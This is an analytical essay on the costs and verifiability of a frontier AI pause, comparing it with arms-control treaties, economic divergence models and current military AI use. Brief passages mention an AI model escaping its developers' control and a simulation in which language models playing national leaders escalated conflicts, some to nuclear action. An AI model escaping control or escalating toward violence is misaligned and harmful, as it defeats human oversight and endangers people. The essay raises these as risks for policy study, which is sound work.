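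A shortage of chips can slow the leader by limiting how much AI it can run. But the leader has more income to spend on chips, so the shortage may hurt the follower more.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. Whatever the length of the head start, the follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead persisted in theory but averaged only about 30% after 20 years. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common. Where investment responded quickly, they occurred in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

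These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma warns against reading the results as a forecast. The values of a were spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, making AI progress self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96% of the ones that ended in a hundredfold gap. Even when a is negative, the chosen ranges favour the leader. Nobody has good data for b and c, so Sytsma let each vary between 0 and 1. Their product therefore averages 0.25, while the size of ad is at most 0.108 when a is negative. These assumptions made it likely that most runs would diverge.

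The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that it works reliably, and that people keep control of it, though many supporters of a pause fear they will lose control. The model does help identify which facts would settle the argument, above all how much better AI speeds up AI research and how quickly rivals can copy the results. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code, which makes a positive value of a easier to believe, but more code does not always mean faster progress.

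A hundredfold economic lead would not necessarily bring military dominance. A much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, and Sytsma leaves open how much of the economic advantage would translate into military power.

### What armed forces do with AI now

Military adoption has been faster than electricity's history would suggest. Project Maven was an experiment with drone video when Horowitz wrote about it. By September 2026, its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

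US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used Claude in war, through Maven, during Operation Epic Fury. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) take the operation as proof that AI is now central to how America fights. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports that another tool, which uses AI agents, is meant to offer commanders new targets within seconds.

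This seems to count against a forecast of the 2050s. But analysing data and supporting decisions are among the uses that Ding and Dafoe expected to matter most, and a count of users doesn't show how much they have changed their work. If commanders can choose targets in seconds but still wait days for munitions, they are like the factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old overhead shaft.

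The Pentagon's dependence on civilian companies fits their theory well. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are versions of products that civilians use. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, uses records that The Intercept obtained by suing to describe close ties between the military and four AI companies. Yet the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from one of the four, Anthropic, by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It could consider this because other American companies sold models of similar quality, and the choice would have been harder for a country with only one good AI company.

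Cyber operations are the area where a lead in AI is most likely to give a military an immediate advantage. An air force that buys better radios has to install them and train its crews, but hackers can use a better model on the day it arrives. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious software flaws faster than people could fix them, so a country that alone had such a model might attack while its rivals were still patching. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has called the weaponisation of AI models concerning, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). However, defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first. How long a cyber lead lasts therefore depends partly on adoption, in this case how quickly hospitals, power companies and ministries install updates.

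### What this means for a pause

If adoption matters most, a frontier pause would take little military power from anyone in its first years. The Pentagon could go on replacing old systems, training staff and connecting today's models to its supply chains. The United States would also keep its lead in computing power and the large pool of engineers that Ding considers its main advantage over China.

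The larger loss of military power would come later, through the economy. If a pause left a country's economy 5% smaller in 2045 than it would otherwise have been, and the country spent the same share of its income on defence, its military budget would also be 5% smaller. The factories and engineers that equip its forces would be less productive too. A rival under the same limits would also lose power, though not necessarily as much. Officials in both defence ministries probably wouldn't notice these losses while the pause was in force.

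If a short lead can be decisive, a pause would have immediate military stakes, because the leader would give up a chance of dominance and the follower would be spared from it. The follower would also have reason to want the pause early. In Sytsma's simulations, some followers waited until the leader was five times richer before restricting its access to chips and other supplies. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of cases with it. Both sides would have to worry about breakout, a secret or sudden return to frontier work, because even a three-month head start sometimes grew into an enormous lead.

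Much of AI's effect on military power comes through the civilian economy. Sytsma's model doesn't include armies. In the model, the leading country pulls ahead because its businesses use AI, learn from using it and earn the money to buy more hardware. An agreement that limited only military AI would not stop this process. A pause on all frontier development could stop it, but would also slow the civilian growth that pays for each country's defence.

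## Can military uses be restrained while civilian ones continue?

A limit on military AI alone would leave hospitals and software firms free to use any model they liked, so civilians would lose very little. But each government would need a way to check that its rival's civilian AI really was civilian. States have faced this problem many times, because almost everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart. They solved it for battleships and long-range missiles, but mostly failed to for satellites and biotechnology.

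### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this record with two properties of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. When the uses are harder to tell apart, a rival has to look more closely. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, so a rival can count battleships from photographs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a photograph of the building doesn't show which it is doing.

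Integration, meaning how deeply a technology is embedded in both military organisations and the civilian economy, determines how much a state reveals by letting inspectors in. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks. But inspectors checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones would also see power systems that foreign competitors would like to copy, and could estimate how many military drones the country could build in a war.

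To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe assembled 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They judged distinguishability by whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether it is developed and deployed differently, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted. They judged integration by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. They rated each technology high or low on each property. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases.

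| Military and civilian versions | Use | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles after 1970 and on weapons in orbit before 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on the other three |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
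| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control. It includes modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and post-1970 space technology.

Long-range rockets provide some of the best evidence, because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while the superpowers remained rivals. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit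 their missiles. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, which certainly helped, but American analysts at the time also stressed how different the rockets had become.

Restraining military uses of space became harder as spacecraft gained abilities that served both civilian and military purposes. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, since spacecraft were few and simple and American intelligence expected to notice a bomb. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and the same manoeuvre could wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s, during which Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspectors would gather might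 create "an unacceptable risk".

This is reasonable evidence, though the dead zone has only five cases and Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves. A bigger problem for applying it to a pause is that they left out electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, because none of these is a weapon or carries one. By their own quick scoring, all three would fall in the dead zone, and no arms control agreement limits them. They sensibly don't count this as support for the theory, since states had little to gain from restraining electricity. The data set therefore has no close precedent for halting a general-purpose technology at its source.

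The disarmament of Germany after the First World War shows that separating the military and civilian uses of a broad technology can require intrusive inspection. The victors wanted German factories to stop making arms but keep making civilian goods to pay for reparations. They told inspectors to distinguish general machinery from machinery meant for war, but many machines could do both, and one firm made artillery under the guise of railway development. Inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China would negotiate as a defeated country.

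### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less, yet the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is fear of cheating. A state could remove that fear by opening its bases and factories to inspection, but Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack.

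In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches for signs of it. Let τ be the chance that the watching state catches an attempt. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds, G is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. The left side is S multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it, either because the weapons appear or because the watching state catches the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

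Suppose a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, success is worth 100, trying costs 2, and the reward is 30. The right side is then 18 and the left side is 6 + 24τ, so τ, the watching state's chance of catching an attempt, must be at least 50%. If satellites and spies already provide a 60% chance, the two states need no inspectors. If they provide only 30%, inspectors have to make up the difference. But if inspections thorough enough to reach 40% would reveal so many weaknesses that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement, no amount of inspection is both sufficient and safe.

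In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the opposite. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. The obstruction left the outside world unconvinced that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, and France would not accept comprehensive limits without them. But governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

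Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology doesn't decide everything. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. But a new leader who wants an agreement still has to find something that inspectors can check.

### Three treaties on dual-use technologies

The choice of what to limit can make checking much easier. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production requires a few large plants that are difficult to disguise. Building the weapon is smaller, quicker work that could be done at many military bases and pass for tests of ordinary explosives.

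The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members from building nuclear weapons but protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy. They may produce enriched uranium and plutonium as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect the plants and account for the material. If a plant reports that it has separated 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find only 90, the missing 10 kilograms are more than the 8 that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh the material, so they don't have to judge anyone's intentions. States accepted these visits partly because nuclear technology is separate from the rest of their armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage, but only in the nuclear industry.

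The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine that would be illegal in an artillery shell. To make this workable, the convention lists chemicals that could contribute to weapons and applies the strictest rules to those with hardly any peaceful use. One listed chemical, thiodiglycol, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A factory that makes or uses large amounts of it must declare them, and inspectors can check the declaration against the plant. Chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets. The inspections put few military secrets at risk, since armed forces used chemical weapons in only a few specialised roles.

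The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans by purpose, covering germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. But it has no standing body of inspectors. A few grams of a pathogen can grow into a large stock, so weighing the material reveals little, and the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

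Banning only certain uses of a technology works best when physical evidence reveals the intended use, such as missing plutonium or an ink factory with far more thiodiglycol than it needs. An agreement restricting only military AI would need equivalent evidence.

### Where AI falls

An agreement to restrain military AI while civilian uses continue could apply to finished military systems, to trained models or to the training runs that produce them. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how well an outsider could tell military from civilian AI at each stage of development.

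Finished systems are the easiest to recognise, because military hardware is specialised. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that could intercept short- and medium-range missiles but did poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin could support its deployment because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. However, the AI inside a weapon is software, so an inspector could count the launchers on a base and still not know whether they need a person's permission to fire. An engineer could also change that requirement with an update the next day. Small drones are harder still to identify, since many military ones look just like civilian camera drones. A planning tool on a military server may have no distinctive hardware.

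Trained models are much harder to classify as civilian or military. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence reports. Converting it may take only fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset and costs far less than the original training. The finished model is a relatively small set of files that someone could copy unnoticed. Inspectors can track plutonium by counting it, but a count would not reveal a copied model because the original would still be there. Inspecting the model itself would expose a company's most valuable secrets, along with any military systems that depend on the same model. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and think efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

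Large training runs are by far the easiest AI activity to observe. They need thousands of advanced chips in buildings that draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. When Hickey wrote, only the Dutch company ASML could make the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A government could track those machines and watch data centres by satellite.

But inspectors who can see a training run may not be able to tell what it is for. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. An inspector who examined the data would find mostly web pages, books and computer code, whether the customer was going to be a hospital or an air force. Often the same model will have both civilian and military users. US Central Command, for example, has used in war the same Claude models that companies use to write software.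 Developers settle the purpose later, through fine-tuning, the software around the model and the choice of customer, when the large, visible part of the work is already over.

A limit on training runs therefore has to be based on size. Inspectors would not need to work out what a model was for, because a run above the limit would break the agreement regardless of who ordered it. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI agreements that forbid military systems but permit similar civilian ones. A pause avoids that difficulty by stopping both, so civilians also lose some benefits. Hickey calls controls on computing "a coarse tool" for this reason.

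A limit on the largest training runs would also miss much military AI. Hickey wrote in 2024 that most models used by armed forces needed much less computing power than frontier models. A drone must carry its own chips, so it can't run a very large model on board, and its software may have come from a training run far below any likely threshold. The limit could therefore block a company's next general-purpose model without affecting the drone's targeting software.

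### Checking a limit on training

Even if inspectors can ignore a model's purpose, they may still learn too much. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. This is weaker than a pause, because both countries could keep building better models, but verifying it raises similar problems.

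To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which sites do secret work, so the inspected government would hold some of the data back. Its rival would then have more doubt about compliance and ask for more access, which would make the inspected government more worried about spying.

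Daley fears that better AI could make this cycle worse. A system good at spotting hidden training runs in power and chip records would also be good at extracting secrets from them. A government deciding which records to hand over has to consider what its rival could infer from them in five years with a stronger model.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would report whether a data centre had kept to the rules and as little else as possible, and the inspected side could check what information had left the building. Chips might use cryptography to prove how much training they had done without revealing how it worked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, equipment that did this perfectly would remove the main obstacle to an agreement. But Daley calls it "conjecture" whether such equipment would hold up against a hostile state. Some leakage is unavoidable anyway, because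 intelligence agencies can combine the reports with what they already know.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they could accept. In early 1963, when negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help where seismographs could not distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but seismology could not determine how many were enough. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. A threshold for training runs would invite similar bargaining, and opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

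The threshold would also become outdated. If a new method let developers train an equally capable model with half the computing power, an unchanged limit would permit a more capable model than its drafters intended. Models can also gain abilities after training by using more computation on each answer. Monitors would have to detect a forbidden training run before the model was finished and copied, and early enough for the other side to respond.

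Daley nevertheless thinks monitoring large training runs is defensible for now, because they leave physical traces while there is still time to act. Monitoring what people do with a finished model would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

### Rules for military AI alone

States could instead regulate how armed forces use AI and leave development alone. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this approach for technologies in the dead zone, because it is easier to observe what a state does than what it possesses. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is difficult to hide, but let countries keep their stocks. Under this approach, however, a violation may come to light only after people have died.

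Hickey, too, thinks limits on weapons are more workable than limits on models, partly because states could keep the economic benefits of AI. For example, a ban on arming a certain class of drone would not take drug discovery tools away from chemists. Hickey worked at OpenAI, which would gain from a policy that limits weapons rather than models, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The main effort to restrain only military uses of AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and incendiary weapons. Midway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally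 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The UN arms conference gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The rules under discussion would have placed almost no burden on civilians, so a low civilian burden is not enough to win over states that want the weapons.

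Rivals have already reached some agreement on a narrower subject, nuclear command. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided for no inspections, but each government has its own reason to comply because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

It is less clear what human control requires. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces uses AI to sort information for commanders and includes plans to bring in nuclear command and communications. A president with ten minutes to decide might make the final choice based on a warning that AI had selected and summarised. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which five language models played national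 decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Simulations are very different from real crises, but the result is a good reason to limit AI advice as well as AI launch decisions.

Those limits would be hard to verify. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

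If these rules worked, they could reduce the risk that machines will kill people without human judgment and that a crisis will escalate faster than leaders can follow. A frontier pause would do little about these serious dangers in the near term, because armed forces could keep putting existing models into weapons.

A ban on military uses would not cover most of the dangers that motivate a pause. If AI began to design its own successors, it would probably do so in a company's data centre, on a project with no military customer. Rules about autonomous weapons or nuclear command would not cover a model that escaped its developers' control or helped a terrorist make a pathogen, or a country that gained an overwhelming lead because its businesses had better AI. A developer could cause any of these outcomes while trying only to cure diseases or sell software.

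States could try to forbid particular abilities in every model, civilian or military. Hickey suggests red lines such as self-replication, with rival governments testing each other's models under a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. This would address more of the dangers that motivate a pause and, like a carve-out, might leave more civilian development alone. But tests can miss abilities nobody thought to look for, and a government would be reluctant to submit a secret model that could, for example, track its rival's mobile missile launchers.

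## How does the cost of a pause differ from the cost of an arms limit?

A verifiable pause would have to restrain civilian AI along with military AI, so countries would lose civilian benefits as well as weapons. If two navies each give up ten battleships, they are about as safe as before and save the price of the ships. When two countries both give up a better AI model, they also save the cost of building it, but their hospitals, laboratories and firms have to do without it.

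Battleships bring a state mostly relative gains, while medicines bring mostly absolute gains. A relative gain comes from being ahead of a rival, so it disappears once the rival catches up. An absolute gain doesn't depend on what the rival has. A cure helps American patients just as much if Chinese patients have it too. When both states hold back, neither falls behind the other, but both go without the absolute gains.

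### Two equal states

Suppose two equally capable states are deciding whether to develop the next stage of AI. Each would gain b from its civilian uses and pay c to develop it. If only one state developed it, that state would also gain m, the military value of being ahead, and the other would lose m. The table compares this technology with a pure weapon that has the same cost and military value. It sets b at 10, c at 1 and m at 5, and leaves out catastrophe for now. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

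| | Pure weapon (b = 0) | General-purpose technology (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop it | −1 each | 9 each |
| Neither develops it | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one develops it | 4 for the developer, −5 for the other | 14 for the developer, −5 for the other |

If both states build the weapon, neither gets ahead, and each is worse off by c, which is 1 here, than if both had refrained. An agreement not to build it spares them that loss. The military gain m doesn't affect this comparison, because equal rivals cancel out each other's advantage. It also cancels for the general-purpose technology, but each state is 9 better off if both develop it than if neither does. On these figures alone, the two states would have no reason to agree on a pause.

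The reason for a pause is the risk of catastrophe. Let L be what each state would lose in one, and D the amount by which a mutual pause lowers its probability. On average the pause then saves each state D × L, and it costs each state b − c. It pays if

D × L > b − c

For the weapon, b is zero, so the right side is −c. The condition holds even if D is zero, because the states save money whether or not the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely. For the general-purpose technology, the right side is positive, so the reduction in risk must be large enough to justify the agreement. If L is 200, D must be more than 9/200, or 4.5 percentage points. A pause that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% would narrowly meet the condition, but one that lowered it to 6% would not.

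Those figures are for a permanent pause, which gives up the entire net gain of 9. A temporary pause mostly postpones that gain. If the delay loses a fifth of it, the cost is 1.8 and the threshold falls to 0.9 points.

However, a temporary pause will probably also reduce the risk by less. A permanent pause could remove all the risk from the next stage. After a temporary one, the states develop the technology anyway, so the pause helps only if they have learned to do it more safely. Suppose the risk without a pause is 4%. A permanent pause would remove at most 4 points, which is less than the 4.5 it needs. A temporary pause during which researchers halved the risk would remove 2 points, more than twice what it needs. If the researchers learned almost nothing, the temporary pause would also fall short.

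Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down, but grants that "capability restraint isn't costless" even if everyone complies. Carlsmith also criticises advocates who talk as though restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly safety research was progressing. In the example, a permanent pause has to reduce the risk by 4.5 points, so a total risk of 1% could never justify one. This result depends heavily on L, though. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, perhaps because it would also deprive future generations of their lives, needs a reduction of only 0.45 points.

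### Costs outside the two-state sum

A country that isn't party to an arms limit usually loses nothing when two rivals build fewer missiles, and it may be safer. Under a pause, its citizens would lose access to better models they would have rented from American or Chinese companies. A country with few doctors, for example, might have gained a lot from a model better at diagnosis. But a pause would also spare these countries their share of any catastrophe, so counting them can strengthen or weaken the case for one. If the rest of the world stood to gain 30 from the next stage and lose 400 in a catastrophe, its threshold for a permanent pause would be 7.5 points, and the threshold for everyone together would be 6.

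Some countries outside the agreement might be able to build frontier models, and could then take the signatories' customers as well as threaten their security. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries that some capable states have not joined. Finke would let members withdraw at four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that they could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up.

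A longer agreement not to build new battleships also saves two navies more money, whereas a longer pause gives up more improvements. That loss can grow faster than the length of the pause because inventions build on one another. For example, if an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 3% a year with frontier development and by 2% without it, a one-year pause would leave output 1 unit lower. After ten years, output would be 12.5 units lower, and the losses over the decade would add up to about 64 units, far more than ten times the first year's loss.

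The safety gains may shrink as a pause goes on, because researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first. A ten-year pause could therefore fail a test that a two-year pause would pass. Carlsmith, who gives a lot of weight to future generations, thinks the reduction in risk could easily justify years of delay, but is less sure about decades.

An arms limit also hurts some people at home, such as shipyard owners and workers. But the government is the only customer for a battleship, so it saves most of what the shipyard loses and could use that money to compensate the workers. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and much of the benefit goes to people who use the models or buy what others make with them. A pause would free little public money to compensate either group.

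Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would lift the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. Other groups might try to keep the limits even after the danger had passed. Patients would find it harder to organise than either of these groups, because nobody can say which patients an undiscovered drug would have saved.

Finally, a state that cheats on a pause gains commercially as well as militarily. In the table, breaking an arms limit is worth 4, while breaking a pause is worth 14 because it adds a civilian gain. A bigger prize requires better detection. If commercial profits raised the cheater's prize from 100 to 120 in the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state would need a 67% chance of catching an attempt instead of 50%.

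These profits are limited because a company can't openly sell a model whose existence would prove that it broke the agreement. But it could use the model in its own laboratories, or sell a better product and attribute the improvement to methods the agreement allowed.

### How clean is the distinction?

A state may also need its weapons against someone outside the agreement, which the comparison so far leaves out. Hoffman (1991), in *Naval Arms Control Wins*, drew this distinction within the US Navy as the Soviet threat receded. Aircraft carriers and amphibious ships were useful in crises such as the one in the Persian Gulf. Attack submarines were mostly for fighting the Soviet fleet, so Hoffman suggested an agreement to scrap most of them, which might leave the United States with 40 attack submarines.

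In the example's terms, b was close to zero for the submarines but not for the carriers. If a weapon's value against third parties exceeds its cost, even an arms limit must also reduce danger to be justified. Concern about third parties helped end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, and Finke quotes his complaint that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

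Some civilian gains from AI, however, are relative. When an American software company uses better AI to win a customer from a Chinese one, America's extra profit is China's loss. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units in b are market share that each state hopes to take from the other. They can't both succeed, so the civilian gain when both develop the technology is 6, and the threshold for a permanent pause falls from 4.5 points to 2.5. Only the transfer of profit cancels out. If the customer also gets a better product, that is an absolute gain that a pause would give up.

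Civilian harms reduce b further. Better models might help criminals commit fraud, put people out of work faster than they can retrain, or make it easier to attack a hospital's computers. If such harms lowered b by another 3 units for each state, the remaining gain would be 3 and the threshold would be 1 point. If they lowered b below c, a pause would benefit each state even if there were no risk of catastrophe, as an arms limit does. However, people can do some of this harm with existing models, so a pause would prevent only the harm that the next models would add.

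Opponents of a pause can argue just as reasonably that 10 is too low, because it leaves out inventions that nobody has thought of yet. If including them raised b to 30, a permanent pause would have to cut the risk by more than 14.5 points.

The term m also does not cancel neatly when one state expects to win the race. That state would give up b − c + m, or 14, and would want risk to fall by more than 7 points. Its rival would give up b − c − m, or 4, and would accept any reduction above 2 points. An agreement can reduce this problem by preserving the two states' relative positions, as the naval powers tried to do in 1922.

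### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build large warships they could hardly afford. Japan's naval spending rose from 83 million yen in 1914 to 484 million in 1921, about a third of the government's budget, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Britain was paying around £1 million a day in interest on its debts, and the American economy had fallen into a depression. Several countries also had political reasons to avoid an arms race, but *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), an official US Navy history, concludes that money mattered most.

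The treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers by total weight. Britain and the United States would eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the three largest navies could not start another such ship until 1931.

Salmond (1922) explains in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the negotiators based these proportions on the strength of the existing navies, rather than on what each country needed or could afford. The treaty thus roughly preserved the powers' relative strength, although Japan resented its smaller share. Negotiators of an AI pause have no measure as simple as tonnage for doing the same.

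John Salmond, a judge who had represented New Zealand at the conference, told his government that the treaty's "primary purpose and significance is financial". He did not think that smaller navies would by themselves discourage nations from going to war, though he hoped that ending the race would remove the temptation to attack a growing rival before it was too late. His argument for the treaty is close to the case in which D is zero, because the powers would save money without becoming weaker against one another.

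Some of the savings were easy to see. Britain had been preparing to build four battleships of nearly 50,000 tons at about £10 million each, and the treaty limited it to two new ships of at most 35,000 tons each. The United States agreed to scrap 15 unfinished ships. It could not recover the $332 million it had already spent on them, but it saved the cost of finishing them, crewing them and later building bigger ones to match whatever Japan built in reply.

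Contemporary estimates of the total savings varied considerably. The New Zealand Herald's *The Naval Holiday* (1922) reported that the US Navy secretary, Edwin Denby, expected to save $70 million in the next year's budget. In November the Taranaki Daily News (1922) reported that Japan's next naval budget would be 276 million yen, a cut of 117 million, or about 30%.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the treaty. A month after Denby's forecast, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives estimated that naval reductions would save $175 million or more the next year, but traced only $9 million of that directly to the conference, as the New Zealand Times' *Naval Reductions* (1922) reported. The $9 million may understate the treaty's effect, since Congress could cut more safely once it knew that Japan and Britain were cutting too.

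American naval spending eventually fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but 1918 was a war year. Hoffman argues that the British and American navies would have been no bigger without the treaties. Voters wanted lower spending, and from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaty allowed. Hoffman thinks the treaties restrained Japan more, so they may account for a larger share of Japan's savings.

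The cost of a pause likewise depends on what would have happened without it. If AI progress was about to stall anyway, a pause would give up very little but also prevent little danger.

Part of the money saved on battleships went into other warships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, according to Hoffman. The powers had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to limit these smaller ships.

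The negotiators also left military aircraft unlimited because aircraft were dual-use. The American plan, set out in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), proposed no limit on naval aircraft because a country could readily convert commercial aircraft to naval use. A committee of experts at the conference reached much the same conclusion, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921). Salmond regretted the omission because aircraft were becoming the most formidable threat to battleships.

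The negotiators left out aircraft, which spared civil aviation any burden but also left the navies free to develop the planes that would replace the battleship's guns as the main weapon at sea. The treaty did limit the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but the navies had room to build more of them and hardly any to build more battleships. Somogyi and Blanton think this encouraged the carrier's rise.

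### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent for the cost of a pause, because it restrained products that civilians used every day. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hair spray and went into foams and electrical components. In the 1970s, scientists warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. According to ACER's *Montreal Protocol*, giving up CFCs looked expensive, and at first nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

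Governments therefore had to weigh the loss of civilian benefits against a global danger they could not yet observe. Finke sees a similar mixture in AI. He compares limits on AI to nuclear and biological weapons treaties because of the size of the danger, and to environmental agreements because people may forgo economic benefits.

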